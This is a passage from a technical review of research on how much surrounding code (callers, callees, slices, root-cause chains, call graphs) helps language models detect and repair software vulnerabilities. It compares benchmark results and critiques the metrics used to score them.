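*DeepDiscovery* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Replacing the component that chooses the starting context in ACoder, a repair system, raised the resolve rate on the same 500 tasks from 70.4% to 78.6%. The new version solved 43 tasks that the old one missed, and missed only two that the old one solved. The gain of 8.2 points is slightly larger than the 7.2 points between the faulty files alone and Sepidband and colleagues' best combination. The result is also surprisingly lopsided for a benchmark with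 this much random variation. In one of Shi's comparisons, for instance, 16 tasks changed from failure to success and 23 changed from success to failure. Repeated runs would show how much of the gain is stable.

### Slices in place of whole files

Sepidband and colleagues always kept the rest of the faulty file, so their poor results for slices do not show whether a slice could replace it. Holloway and Elenberg tested this in *On the Role of Context Granularity in LLM-Driven Program Repair* (2024). For each of 109 Java bugs that a one-line change could fix, they gave GPT-4 the faulty line with one of six kinds of context and asked for the corrected line. Their slices ran backwards from the faulty line.

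A patch in the table below counts as correct if it is equivalent to the developers' fix. The token figures are the published totals divided by 109.

| Context | Tokens per bug | Passed the tests | Correct | Correct share of passing patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty line only | 19 | 23 | 11 | 48% |
| Five lines on either side | 60 | 34 | 23 | 68% |
| Whole method | 147 | 45 | 25 | 56% |
| Slice | 438 | 28 | 22 | 79% |
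| Whole class | 2,581 | 41 | 24 | 59% |
| Whole file | 3,040 | 47 | 28 | 60% |

Whole files produced the most correct patches, but slices produced the highest proportion of correct ones. Only 6 patches from slices passed the tests without being correct, compared with 19 from whole files. This difference matters in security work because a patch that passes the tests but leaves the flaw open may be worse than no patch. If someone reviews every patch, however, the six additional correct patches from whole files probably matter more.

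With so few patches, the difference between 79% and 60% is not statistically significant by conventional standards. It may also be due to the position of the faulty line rather than to slicing itself, since Holloway and Elenberg note that this line always came last in a slice, where the model was less likely to overlook it. Even the whole files averaged only about 3,000 tokens, so the experiment hardly tested long inputs. Most of the improvement came from the first few dozen tokens of context, as adding five lines on either side of the faulty line raised the number of correct patches from 11 to 23.

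The slices were about three times as long as the methods, which suggests that they often included code from outside those methods. Slicing seems most useful for following a dependency out of the faulty function. *CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built such slices by running a failing test and keeping the executed statements that influenced the failure. In one of its Java examples, a text buffer's search function found a word that the program had already deleted, because it searched the buffer's full capacity, including leftover characters past the end of the current text. The line that shortens the text is in another method. The slice gave the model that line with little of the code around it.

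Wu and colleagues' system, using DeepSeek-V3, correctly repaired 313 bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. Without the slices of program code, it repaired 230, so adding relevant code from outside the faulty function helped. The researchers did not compare these slices with whole files, but they did compare a slice of the failing test with the full test. The system repaired 313 bugs with the slice. Including the irrelevant parts of the test reduced that to 282, while leaving out necessary parts, by giving only the failing line and its error message, reduced it much further, to 193.

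For a vulnerability, a proof of concept could supply the failing run that this kind of slicing needs, but the slice would cover only the path that the proof of concept takes. In libgit2, a slice from a crash in `recv_pkt` would include the code that led to that crash but leave out `parse_report`, which needs the same protection.

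## Adding callers and callees to a suspect function

Sepidband and colleagues pointed out callers and callees without adding their code to the prompt. Lira and colleagues added the code, but they tested detection, not repair. They took 509 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python from ReposVul, a dataset built from the fixes for published vulnerabilities, and gave four models one vulnerable function at a time. Each model had to explain any flaw it found and then answer 1 for vulnerable or 0 for safe. The prompt contained the function alone, with its direct callees, or with its direct callers.

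### Fewer flaws flagged

The researchers could not extract callers or callees for every function, so the three groups differ in size. GPT-4.1 Mini judged 451 functions on their own but only 237 with callees. The table therefore covers only functions that appear in both groups and gives the share each model flagged as vulnerable.

| Model | Alone, then with callees | Alone, then with callers |
|---|---|---|
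| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% → 97.9% | 96.8% → 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 95.5% | 99.3% → 96.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% → 84.2% | 87.8% → 77.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% → 54.0% | 70.6% → 69.2% |

Adding callees reduced the number of functions GPT-4.1 Mini flagged from 175 to 128 out of 237, while Haiku's results barely changed. Of the 12 comparisons that Lira and colleagues tested, three were statistically significant: GPT-4.1 Mini's drop with callees, GPT-5 Mini's drop with callers, and the difference between GPT-4.1 Mini's results with callees (46.5%) and with callers (68.2%) on the 129 functions that had both. They write that all three favour less context, but that isn't quite right for the last one, because both prompts contained extra code and were about equally long on average. In that comparison, the choice of added functions seems to have mattered more than the amount of code.

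Adding callees roughly doubled the average C prompt, from 2,367 tokens to 4,785, while adding callers instead raised it to 4,586. The input cost rose accordingly. Like Sepidband and colleagues' experiment, this one varies the supplied context rather than the window size. It also tests mostly C. Of the 237 functions with callees, 204 were in C, 27 in Python and six in C++.

### A test without safe functions

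Every function in the test was vulnerable, so accuracy is the same as recall, as Lira and colleagues acknowledge. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100%, and Gemini 3 Flash gave that answer for all 157 functions in one of its comparisons.

GPT-4.1 Mini's drop from 73.8% to 54.0% could mean that adding callees made the model worse at recognizing vulnerable code, or just less likely to flag any code as vulnerable. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to test it on the fixed version of each function. If it flagged fewer of those too, a lower overall tendency to flag code would explain at least part of the drop.

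A simple calculation by Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, shows how misleading recall can be here. Suppose a model flags every function with the same probability *p*, whatever the code. It will flag the vulnerable version and clear the fixed one in *p*(1 − *p*) of pairs. At GPT-4.1 Mini's two flag rates, that gives:

- function alone: 0.738 × 0.262 ≈ 19%
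- with callees: 0.540 × 0.460 ≈ 25%

So a model that can't detect flaws could lose 20 points of recall and gain six points of paired accuracy. Cichoń and Dmitruk correct for this by subtracting the share of pairs that the model gets backwards. For a model that guesses at random, that share is also *p*(1 − *p*), so the corrected score is zero.

Real models lean heavily towards one answer. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of the 1,000 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk pooled from several sources. It got only 11% of the pairs right, but had the highest F1 score of the seven models they compared on that set. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 correlated strongly with how often a model flagged both versions (a rank correlation of 0.86) and only weakly with paired accuracy (0.16).

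Haiku's scores may have stayed steady for the same reason. A model that flags nearly everything will score near 100% whatever code surrounds the function, and has almost no room to improve.

The models' explanations are some evidence that they were not flagging functions blindly. One reviewer read Haiku's explanations for 251 functions shown alone and judged that 243 gave the right type of flaw, location and cause. Guesswork would not produce that many, although Haiku may have recognised some published vulnerabilities from its training data. GPT-4.1 Mini explained 229 of the 251 correctly, yet it flagged only about 76% of the functions it was shown alone. Either the sample over-represented functions it had flagged, or the model sometimes described a flaw correctly and then answered that the function was safe. The second possibility would fit the idea that its threshold for answering "vulnerable"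 matters as much as its understanding of the code.

### What a function can't show by itself

Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, argue against judging a function in isolation, because its own code usually doesn't show whether it makes a program vulnerable. In one of their examples, from TensorFlow Lite, a function divides by a number that its caller supplies. The program crashes if that number is zero. If every caller rules out zero, there is no vulnerability, even though the function's code is the same.

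To see how common this is, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours reviewing 300 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. They confirmed 151 as the source of a real vulnerability and judged that all 151 required outside context. They also took 90 functions labelled as safe and constructed plausible contexts that would make 82 of them vulnerable.

Detectors that see only the function still score well on such datasets. Risse and colleagues suspect that these detectors rely on shortcuts, because a simple classifier given only word counts reached an F1 score of 86% on BigVul, where the best published detector reached 96%. On DiverseVul, the word-count classifier reached only 11%, compared with 48% for the best detector, so not every dataset offers such an easy shortcut.

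*VulValidate* (2026) rechecked many of the 151 functions by running the code and disagreed with Risse and colleagues' labels in 21 cases. In 17 of these, it found evidence of a defect in a function that they had labeled secure.

"All 151" also reflects a strict standard, since most reviewers would flag a missing check on a divisor without first reading every caller. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 assess 138 vulnerable functions, with a summary of each confirmed flaw, and it judged that 71.7% needed evidence from outside the function. Of those, 60% needed the code of a callee and 19% needed a caller's checks. Whether the share is 71.7% or all, it is high enough to make a yes-or-no verdict on a lone function unreliable. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) addresses this by asking for the condition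 under which a function fails, such as a caller passing zero, instead of a verdict.

This argument gives reason to doubt the near-perfect scores in the ReposVul experiment. If most functions can't be judged alone, a model that scores 98% on them is probably flagging possible flaws, and the test counts every possible flaw as real. *Graph Is the Verifier* tested GPT-5.5 on lone functions, both vulnerable and fixed. The model caught 93.8% of the vulnerable ones, but its overall accuracy was only 56.1%.

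A callee's code can correctly change a model's verdict on the caller, from safe to vulnerable or the reverse. *VULPO* (2025) describes a hardware driver function that uses the result of a call without checking for a null pointer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, consistently classified such code as safe when given only the caller. It identified the missing check when it was also given the called functions, whose code shows that the result can be null when memory runs out.

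Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, give an example of a false alarm that the callee's code rules out. GPT-4o flagged a function that developers had already fixed, on the grounds that a request for more memory might fail and return a null pointer. The concern was reasonable, but the callee, `erealloc`, stops the program if the request fails.

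In a test like the ReposVul one, a model might flag the earlier, vulnerable version of that function because of the same mistake about `erealloc` and get full credit. Given the callee's code, it would correct that mistake. If it still missed the real flaw, it would then label the function safe and lose a point, even though its reasoning had improved.

Li, Xu and colleagues argue that models look bad at detection because most tests withhold context. DeepSeek-R1 reached 67% accuracy on the 2,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code they built, which include callees and type declarations. A judge model also checked whether each explanation matched the known flaw. Most earlier tests had no such check, so the 67% can't be compared directly with lower scores elsewhere. The choice of context also matters, as *ChainVul* (2026) reports better detection when the added code follows the flaw's root cause.

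### Selecting context and training a model to use it

In *Beyond Function-Level Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested raw context on both vulnerable and safe functions, whereas the ReposVul experiment had no safe ones. They trained CodeBERT and UniXcoder on three datasets, once with the function alone and once with its callers, callees and global variables appended. Half the functions were vulnerable, so guessing would score 50%.

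Raw context lowered accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. On PrimeVul, one of the three datasets, context raised CodeBERT's recall from 63.0% to 72.9% but lowered its accuracy from 53.2% to 52.5%, because the model flagged more functions as vulnerable, including safe ones. A test without safe functions would have shown only the ten-point gain in recall.

Truncation probably explains part of the raw-context result. The input was limited to 1,024 tokens, and a single function could fill it, leaving no room for context. Across the full collection, functions averaged almost eight callees and between five and six global variables. Most of that code can't have fitted. CodeBERT's standard version reads only 512 tokens, so it may have received even less.

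Truncation could easily explain why the context failed to help, since the callee that mattered may have been cut. If the function came first and stayed whole, truncation is a weaker explanation for why the context did harm. The scores don't separate functions whose context fitted from those whose context did not, so the size of the effect is unknown. The drop in the ReposVul experiment must have another cause, because its prompts were short relative to the models' context windows.

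The system that Li and colleagues propose, CPRVul, tries to shorten the context and to teach a model how to use it. It works in five steps:

1. Software builds a code property graph, which combines a program's syntax, control flow and data flow, and uses it to find the function's callers, callees and global variables.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a short security profile of each. A caller's profile, for example, covers where its data comes from and whether anything checks it.
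3. GPT-4.1 scores each item's relevance to the function, and the system keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit.
4. For the training examples, GPT-4.1 writes a structured explanation of why the function is vulnerable or safe.
5. The researchers train an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to produce such explanations and a verdict from the function and its selected context.

The next table gives accuracy on the three datasets. "Selected context" is the output of the first three steps.

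| Model and method | PrimeVul | TitanVul | CleanVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder, function alone | 56.7% | 63.7% | 58.2% |
| UniXcoder, raw context | 54.2% | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| UniXcoder, selected context | 55.3% | 62.9% | 54.8% |
| Qwen 32B, selected context but no reasoning | 52.5% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| Qwen 32B, reasoning but no selection | 65.4% | 72.2% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 32B, full CPRVul | 67.8% | 73.8% | 64.9% |

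Selected context didn't help UniXcoder, and CodeBERT did worse with it. This context was compact and chosen to fit, which further suggests that truncation was not the only problem. Qwen did little better than guessing until the researchers trained it to reason, after which selected context added 1.6 to 2.4 points.

Most of CPRVul's lead over UniXcoder therefore comes from the reasoning training and probably from the much larger model. Choosing the context well contributes a little. Even the full system is wrong on about a third of PrimeVul's functions, most of which are short enough to read in a minute or two.

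The effect also varied by type of flaw. Accuracy on access-control flaws in PrimeVul rose from 52.1% to 79.2%, perhaps because the relevant permission check is often in a caller. Accuracy fell from 69.0% to 62.1% on double frees in TitanVul, where a program releases the same memory twice. Finding a double free requires following the order of events along different paths, and a list of profiles omits much of that information. Both groups are small (48 and 29 functions), so these figures are only suggestive.

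One weakness of the training is that GPT-4.1 saw the developers' fix and the published description of the flaw before it wrote its explanations. *Graph Is the Verifier*, a later paper with the same lead author, warns that this leads a model to justify a known answer instead of investigating. Its teacher model received only the category of the flaw and had to look up callers and callees itself. The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter model to do the same.

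The reward used in that training mattered a great deal, even with the same access to the surrounding code. When the researchers rewarded only correct verdicts, the small model flagged both versions in 31.7% of pairs and had a paired accuracy of 27.7%. When they also rewarded it for naming the right type of flaw and citing the same evidence as the teacher, it flagged both in 19.0% of pairs and its paired accuracy rose to 37.8%.

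### Related functions as vectors

CTX-Coder, the detector built by Wang and colleagues, puts only the suspect function in its text prompt. An ordinary Llama 3.1 model first turns up to ten related functions into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. The detector is the same Llama model with eight extra cross-attention layers, one after every four of its original layers, which let it use those vectors as it processes the suspect function.

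In its standard form, cross-attention computes

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

Here *Q* comes from the tokens of the suspect function, *K* and *V* come from the vectors of the related functions, and *d* is the length of the vectors in *Q* and *K*. The product *QK*ᵀ scores how well each token of the suspect function matches each token of the related code. The softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the layer uses them to mix in information from *V*. A related function that doesn't match gets little weight, so in principle it causes little distraction.

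To teach the new layers to use these vectors, Wang and colleagues first trained the model to write out a function's code from its vectors alone, then to pick out and write one named function from the vectors of several. CTX-Coder had an F1 score of 78.1% on their test set with this preparation and 42.7% without it. A Llama 3.1 model of the usual design, also given the related functions, scored 57.9% after training on the same detection data. However, CTX-Coder's extra preparation covered more than 370,000 functions, so the gap between the two models doesn't isolate the effect of cross-attention.

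The F1 scores below show how the models coped with longer code.

| Model | Under 150 lines | 150–299 lines | 300 lines or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTX-Coder | 84.4% | 80.2% | 59.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.8% | 58.3% | 54.5% |
| SecGPT 14B | 75.4% | 53.5% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8% | 42.0% | 35.8% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 66.5% | 38.9% | 27.8% |

The 5.01% drop in CTX-Coder's score that Wang and colleagues emphasise is only the relative change from the first column to the second. Qwen 2.5 14B's score fell by 24.0% over the same interval. From the first column to the last, CTX-Coder's score fell by 29.5% and Qwen's by 29.0%. CTX-Coder's unusual robustness therefore ends at around 300 lines, or roughly 3,000 tokens.

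Wang and colleagues drew the safe functions in this test at random from the latest versions of the projects, rather than using fixed versions of the vulnerable functions. The vulnerable functions came from older versions, just before a fix. A model could exploit differences between the two groups that have nothing to do with security, as the word-count classifier did. But they counted a detection as correct only if the model named the right type of flaw, so a model that flagged every function would not have scored well. Each column also contains different functions, and the longer ones may be harder for reasons other than length.

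### From a verdict to a patch

Some systems scan a program and try to repair whatever they flag, so they never try to fix a flaw that the scan misses. If GPT-4.1 Mini did the scanning, adding callees would shorten the list of flaws to repair by 47 out of 237. A system that starts from a proof of concept or a published report doesn't have this problem, because the flaw has already been found. It needs the callers and callees to decide where and how to change the code.

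Detection is still relevant to that decision because detection and repair both require a model to connect a function with the code around it. A model that can't use a callee to recognise a missing check is unlikely to use that callee well when adding the check. But success at detection doesn't imply success at repair, because a model can correctly flag a function without identifying what its callers require from a fix.

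The function labelled "vulnerable" may not be the one that needs editing. Risse and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, for about a quarter of the vulnerabilities studied, the patch and the code where the flaw takes effect are in different functions. When either the caller or the callee could have contained the missing check, their reviewers labelled only the callee as vulnerable. That rule is reasonable for labelling, but a developer might have good reasons to put the check in the caller.

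The ReposVul experiment came closest to testing repair when its reviewer scored how complete the explanations were. The top mark required a way to exploit the flaw or a suggestion for fixing it, and Haiku earned it for 235 of 251 functions. But the reviewer read only explanations of functions shown alone, so we can't tell from the scores whether adding callers or callees would have improved the advice. No one applied the suggested fixes either, so advice to reject empty lines in libgit2's parser could earn the top mark and still lead to a patch that returns the wrong error code.

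## Supplying the code behind the root cause: the ChainVul benchmark

Many of a function's callers and callees have nothing to do with a given flaw in it, so adding them all to a prompt, as in the ReposVul experiment, can obscure the few that matter. JitVul, a 2025 benchmark, instead let agents choose which callers and callees to open. *ChainVul*, from November 2026, gave models only the code that each flaw depends on, which researchers had identified in advance.

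### Agents that choose what to open

*Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* (Yildiz, Teo and colleagues, 2025) builds JitVul from 879 published vulnerabilities, pairing each flawed function with its fixed version. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judged every function in three setups. Each model was given the function alone, given it with the five callers and callees whose text most resembled it, or run as an agent that could list a function's callers and callees and open their code. "Step by step" in the table means the model was also prompted to reason in steps.

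| Setup | GPT-4o, F1 | GPT-4o, paired accuracy | GPT-4o-mini, F1 | GPT-4o-mini, paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 66.0% | 1.0% | 56.0% | 3.4% |
| Function alone, step by step | 62.2% | 15.0% | 65.1% | 3.4% |
| Five callers and callees | 63.3% | 1.0% | 52.7% | 2.1% |
| Five callers and callees, step by step | 62.6% | 18.7% | 66.1% | 4.9% |
| Agent | 57.8% | 17.6% | 56.6% | 12.6% |
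| Agent, step by step | 58.1% | 19.1% | 56.9% | 16.8% |

The agents had the best paired accuracy with every prompt that Yildiz and colleagues tried. The agents' F1 scores were lower than those of models given the function alone in all four GPT-4o comparisons and in two of the four with GPT-4o-mini. But a model that flagged every function as vulnerable would have an F1 score of 66.7% here, higher than any in the table, and a paired accuracy of zero.

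Much of the agents' advantage may come from reasoning rather than the code they fetched. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, with no extra code, raised its paired accuracy from 1.0% to 15.0%. The agent's prompt already required it to write down its thoughts before each action, so the comparison between basic prompts mixes the effect of reasoning with that of the fetched code. Once every setup reasoned step by step, GPT-4o's agent led the fixed selection of callers and callees by only half a point, though GPT-4o-mini's agent still led by 12 points.

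None of these results is good in absolute terms. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right. The correction that Cichoń and Dmitruk use, which subtracts the pairs a model gets backwards, can also be written another way:

correct pairs − reversed pairs = recall − false positive rate

Yildiz and colleagues report a precision of around 50% for every method. At exactly 50%, a model flags fixed functions as often as vulnerable ones, and the corrected score is zero. If GPT-4o's basic agent had a precision of 55%, its F1 score implies a corrected score of about 11 points. The agents probably told some vulnerable functions from fixed ones, but part of their gain may come from answering "vulnerable" less uniformly. Reversed pairs also tended to increase with paired accuracy, which fits that explanation.

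In libpcap, a library for capturing network traffic, a function in the remote-capture server opened a source named by the client without checking whether it was a URL. Given only the function, GPT-4o reported a buffer overflow in both the vulnerable and the fixed version. The agent opened the function's caller, saw how client requests reached it, and judged both versions correctly. However, it described the flaw only as improper input validation, without saying that the flaw let someone make the server send requests on their behalf.

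Later tests of the same approach were less encouraging. In *Graph Is the Verifier*, Li and colleagues ran JitVul's agent, with its released prompts and tools, on their own test set, and it got 5.1% of pairs right. Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven newer models 200 JitVul pairs without any surrounding code, and their paired accuracy ranged from 9% to 23%, about the same as the GPT-4o agents'. JitVul's vulnerabilities come from PrimeVul, an older public dataset, so the newer models may have seen them in training.

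### What a root cause chain contains

A root cause chain describes how a flaw arises without tying it to one path through the program. In *ChainVul*, it is a pair (Λ, Φ). Λ is a set of key statements, without which the flaw can't occur, and supporting statements, which only connect the key ones. Φ is a set of conditions on those statements that specify where the bad value starts, how it travels and where it does harm. Unlike a slice, a chain leaves out statements irrelevant to the flaw.

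The benchmark's worked example comes from NeoMutt, an email client. The function `nntp_fetch_headers`, which fetches message headers from a news server, asks a helper in another file, `mutt_mem_calloc`, to allocate memory for a list of messages. If the requested number or size is zero, the helper returns a null pointer. The conditions are:

- source: `mutt_mem_calloc` returns a null pointer
- propagation: `nntp_fetch_headers` stores it in `fc.messages`
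- sink: one of two later statements reads through `fc.messages`

The helper's return statement and the two later reads are the key statements. The supporting statements include the assignment and the helper's test for zero. One of the reads is inside a branch, but the flaw doesn't depend on taking that branch, because the program can reach the other read without it.

`nntp_fetch_headers` has 67 direct callers and callees, but only one, the helper, matters to this flaw. Including all 67 in the prompt would add a lot of irrelevant code, while including only the patched function would not show the model whether the helper can return null.

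The helper also clarifies the public description. The flaw appears to be the one in INCIBE's *CVE-2018-14361* (2018), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, which describes NeoMutt continuing after a memory allocation fails. In ChainVul's simplified code, however, the helper ends the program if the allocation fails and returns null only when the caller requests zero bytes. Someone who read the description and the patched function, but not the helper, would probably get the cause slightly wrong.

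They might still get the fix right, because the code that explains a flaw isn't always needed to repair it. The developers added a two-line check to `nntp_fetch_headers` that returns an error if the pointer is null, which a careful programmer could have written without opening the helper.

### How much code the chains need

A language model built each chain, starting from the lines changed by the developers' patch and a summary of the public discussion of the flaw. It used Joern, a program-analysis tool, to search for related statements until every important function call in the chain either had a self-explanatory name or had its code included. For example, a call to `mutt_mem_calloc` needs its code included, unlike a call to the standard function `calloc`. Software discarded any statement that did not match the source code.

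The 1,000 samples are all in C or C++. Human annotators checked 100 of the chains and found that they contained 87.8% of the key statements on average and the conditions were correct in 98 of them. The tested models are given more than the chain itself, because the text includes the whole of every function, type definition or other block of code that contains a statement from the chain.

The patch involves more than one function in 40.8% of *ChainVul* samples, while the chain does in 70.3%. The latter is close to the 71.7% of functions that needed outside evidence in Li and colleagues' sample. Both figures depend on a language model's judgment, and ChainVul's may be somewhat high because a second function seems to count even if it contributes only a supporting statement. But the gap between patch and chain is large enough to show that a patch is a poor guide to how much code a flaw involves.

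The selected code had a median length of 2,200 tokens and contained 97.4% of the key statements. The patched functions alone were slightly shorter but missed many more key statements. Whole patched files, or all callers and callees within one or two calls, were 3 to 100 times larger and still contained fewer of the key statements. One possible reason is that following calls collects only functions, while a chain may also depend on a type definition or a global variable.

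The relevant code for a typical flaw in this collection would have fitted into the 4,096-token window of a 2021 Codex model. Even the largest of the mechanical expansions, at very roughly 200,000 tokens, would fill about a fifth of a current million-token window. If a current model misses one of these flaws, the length of the relevant code is unlikely to be the reason.

A large window could still help, because nobody knows in advance which 2,200 tokens are relevant. The process that produced the chains used both the fix and the public description of the flaw. A system without that information has to search for the relevant code or read much more than it needs. ChainVul also excludes repositories of 200 megabytes or more, so it leaves out some of the largest projects, where searching is presumably hardest.

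### What the added code did for detection

The researchers tested GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 300 of the samples, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash both with and without its reasoning mode. Each model reported the flaws it found in the vulnerable and fixed versions, once when given the code changed by the patch and once when given the code selected by the chain. Where the chain added code, it raised F1 by 7.5 to 13.0 points and paired accuracy by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

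This result is better than those from the experiments with raw callers and callees. It is also harder to explain by a change in how readily the models flag code, because a report counted only if it described the right flaw. In the NeoMutt example, a report that a different pointer might be null would not count, even though it concerns the same function and the same type of flaw.

Part of the gain may come from the scoring rule, though, which requires a report to cite every key statement. In the NeoMutt example, one of these is the return statement in the helper, which a model that received only `nntp_fetch_headers` could not cite. Even if the model correctly warned that the function used a possibly null pointer without checking it, a strict judge would count the flaw as missed. The rule makes sense for testing whether models understand root causes, but it means the scores partly measure whether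 a model could see the lines it had to cite.

The judge, GPT-5.5, was also one of the tested models. It agreed with human annotators on 66% to 78% of reports, depending on which model had written the report. Human decisions on 100 samples ranked the four configurations in the same order, but this doesn't confirm the size of the gain from added code. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026), a study of detection agents, used a judge that was not among its tested models. That judge agreed with two security researchers in 96% and 94% of 50 cases, but its task was easier because it checked explanations only for vulnerable functions that a model had already flagged.

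Even with the chain's code in the prompt, three of the four configurations in *ChainVul* had F1 scores 5.2 to 11.0 points lower on flaws with wider chains than on those where the chain added nothing. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, did about equally well on both. The other models seem to have had difficulty connecting the code they were given.

When GPT-5.5 was run on all 1,000 samples, the added code tended to help most with flaws that involve a sequence of operations, such as releasing memory twice (a double free) or using it after release. It helped less with injection and with wrong calculations, where the faulty line is often enough to identify the flaw. By contrast, performance on double frees dropped with CPRVul, which gave the model profiles of related functions instead of their code.

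### Finding the code and using it

Detection can fail because the model never finds the relevant code, or because it finds the code and draws the wrong conclusion. A larger window mainly helps with the first problem.

*ChainVul* includes two tests of how much searching for code hinders the agents mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Each agent ran with GPT-5.5 and with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in its non-reasoning mode. In one test, the researchers replaced every line outside the selected code with a placeholder and told the agent where the visible code was. Scores improved only marginally, which suggests that searching was not the main difficulty.

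The other test recorded which key statements the agents had opened. On 100 samples, the agents had read 95.6% of the key statements for flaws they detected and 87.2% for flaws they missed, so most failures don't look like failed searches. Searching may still explain some failures, because there is a small difference between the two figures and an average of 87.2% could include cases where the agent missed the one statement that mattered.

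To test how well models use the code, the researchers gave the same selected code to a plain model and to an agent built on that model. The agent loop raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's F1 by 11.7 points and its paired accuracy by 15.0 points. Since both setups had the same code, the gain can't come from finding more of it. The model's reasoning mode was off, so the loop may have helped by letting it work through the code over several turns. The experiment didn't include agents with reasoning mode on, which would help test this explanation.

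The agent loop did not help GPT-5.5, whose scores fell by 0.5 to 1.4 points. This drop is too small to count as a loss, because Sam-Bodden found that results can change between identical runs even with a model's randomness setting at zero. A gain of 15 points on 300 samples is much harder to attribute to chance.

Sun and Meng found a similar gap between having access to code and judging it well, using 100 pairs of vulnerable and fixed Python functions. In their system, DREA, a planner model hypothesises a possible flaw and requests evidence, and a smaller explorer model searches the repository and returns organised findings. The table compares DREA with simpler setups, all using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the main model. The corrected score is recall minus the false positive rate, and the token counts are for tokens processed by the main model.

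| What the main model had | Paired accuracy | Corrected score (points) | Tokens per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 19% | 7 | 3,000 |
| Whole file | 26% | 16 | 20,000 |
| Search tools of its own | 24% | 9 | 442,000 |
| A separate explorer (DREA) | 42% | 35 | 88,000 |

With its own search tools, the model could open anything in the repository, yet it did worse than with one file. It caught more of the vulnerable functions (73% against 57%) but also flagged 64% of the fixed ones. DREA did much better while its main model processed a fifth as much text. One plausible explanation is that too much raw code hurts performance, which would be a reason not to fill a large window. But DREA's explorer was a different model that also pointed out possible security problems, so it contributed analysis as well as shortening the text. Sun and Meng acknowledge that they can't fully separate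 these effects.

When DREA missed a vulnerable function, it had used 37% more tokens on average than when it caught one, with about the same number of tool calls. As with the repair agents discussed earlier, difficult cases may both take longer and fail more often. With DREA, DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions, but the judge found the explanation correct for only 36 of them. A repair based on one of the other 44 explanations could easily change the wrong code.

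### From the root cause to a patch

*ContextBench* (2026) shows the same gap between finding and using code in repair. Developers marked the code needed to resolve 1,136 GitHub issues, and software recorded which code the agents opened. Before submitting a patch, each agent also had to list the code it considered essential. The agents left off this list between 17.9% (GPT-5) and 43.5% (Devstral 2) of the relevant code they had opened. The two models that left out the most also resolved the fewest issues, but four models are too few to show that the omissions caused the failures, and an agent may use code that it forgets to list.

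*ChainVul* did not test patch writing, so its results apply most directly to the diagnosis that comes before a repair. The repair setting is more favourable in one respect, because someone repairing a published flaw already has its description, and perhaps a proof of concept, and can realistically use that information to select code. It would still be unrealistic to start from the lines that the developers later changed.

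A patch can also depend on code outside the chain. The NeoMutt fix makes `nntp_fetch_headers` return −1 when the pointer is null, which is safe only if its callers treat −1 as an error. Those callers don't cause the flaw, so they aren't in the chain.

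## Call graphs for stronger and weaker models

A call graph is much shorter than the code it describes, so it can show a model how distant functions connect without a large context window. How much this helps may depend on how well the model can trace those connections itself. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) gave call graphs to four models of differing strength and counted the security flaws each found in a working program. They report large gains for the weaker models and almost none for the strongest, but they changed the prompt at the same time.

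### The program and the eight conditions

The program is a TypeScript gateway that passes requests to language-model providers. Its source code was public, but its flaws had not been published, so the models couldn't recall descriptions of them. The models reviewed about 150 files using DeepSec, an open-source security harness from Vercel. Each model rechecked its own findings, and a new finding counted only if it also passed a review by a model from another family and an executable test.

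In the first experiment, 24 combinations of model and agent software each reviewed the program twice with the same prompt. Together they found 265 distinct security flaws, 38 of which appeared in only one model's results. The best model, GLM-5.3, averaged 121 flaws per run and found 160 distinct flaws over its two runs.

The second experiment used four models: GPT-5.5, which Galea Curmi and Wilde treat as the frontier model, the cheaper Composer-2.5, and two open models, GLM-5.1 and the small Gemma-4-31B. Each ran twice in eight conditions. The minimal prompt simply asked for vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt added an expert role, a severity scale, a list of flaw categories and advice on avoiding false alarms. The other six conditions added one of the following to the engineered prompt:

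- a call graph built with CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, plus notes on inputs, sensitive operations and checks in the code
- a similar graph and notes built with another tool, Trailmark
- a small part of the Trailmark graph, plus a tool for querying the rest
- the notes without a graph
- general project documents and configuration files, without a graph or notes
- the Trailmark graph, notes and documents together

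### Separating the graph from the prompt

The main measure weights each flaw by severity, from five points for a critical flaw to two for a minor one. The score rose by 86% for Gemma, 36% for GLM-5.1, 20% for Composer and 2% for GPT-5.5 from the minimal prompt to the engineered prompt with the CodeQL graph. Models assigned the severities, and maintainers' feedback suggested that they were usually too high, but the unweighted counts put the four models in the same order.

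The steady decline from 86% to 20% comes mostly from the different starting points. Gemma gained 46.5 points, GLM-5.1 gained 42.5 and Composer gained 50.5, which are similar amounts. GPT-5.5 differs more clearly from these three, with a gain of 6 points.

The table below separates the prompt from the added context. It gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run, without severity weighting.

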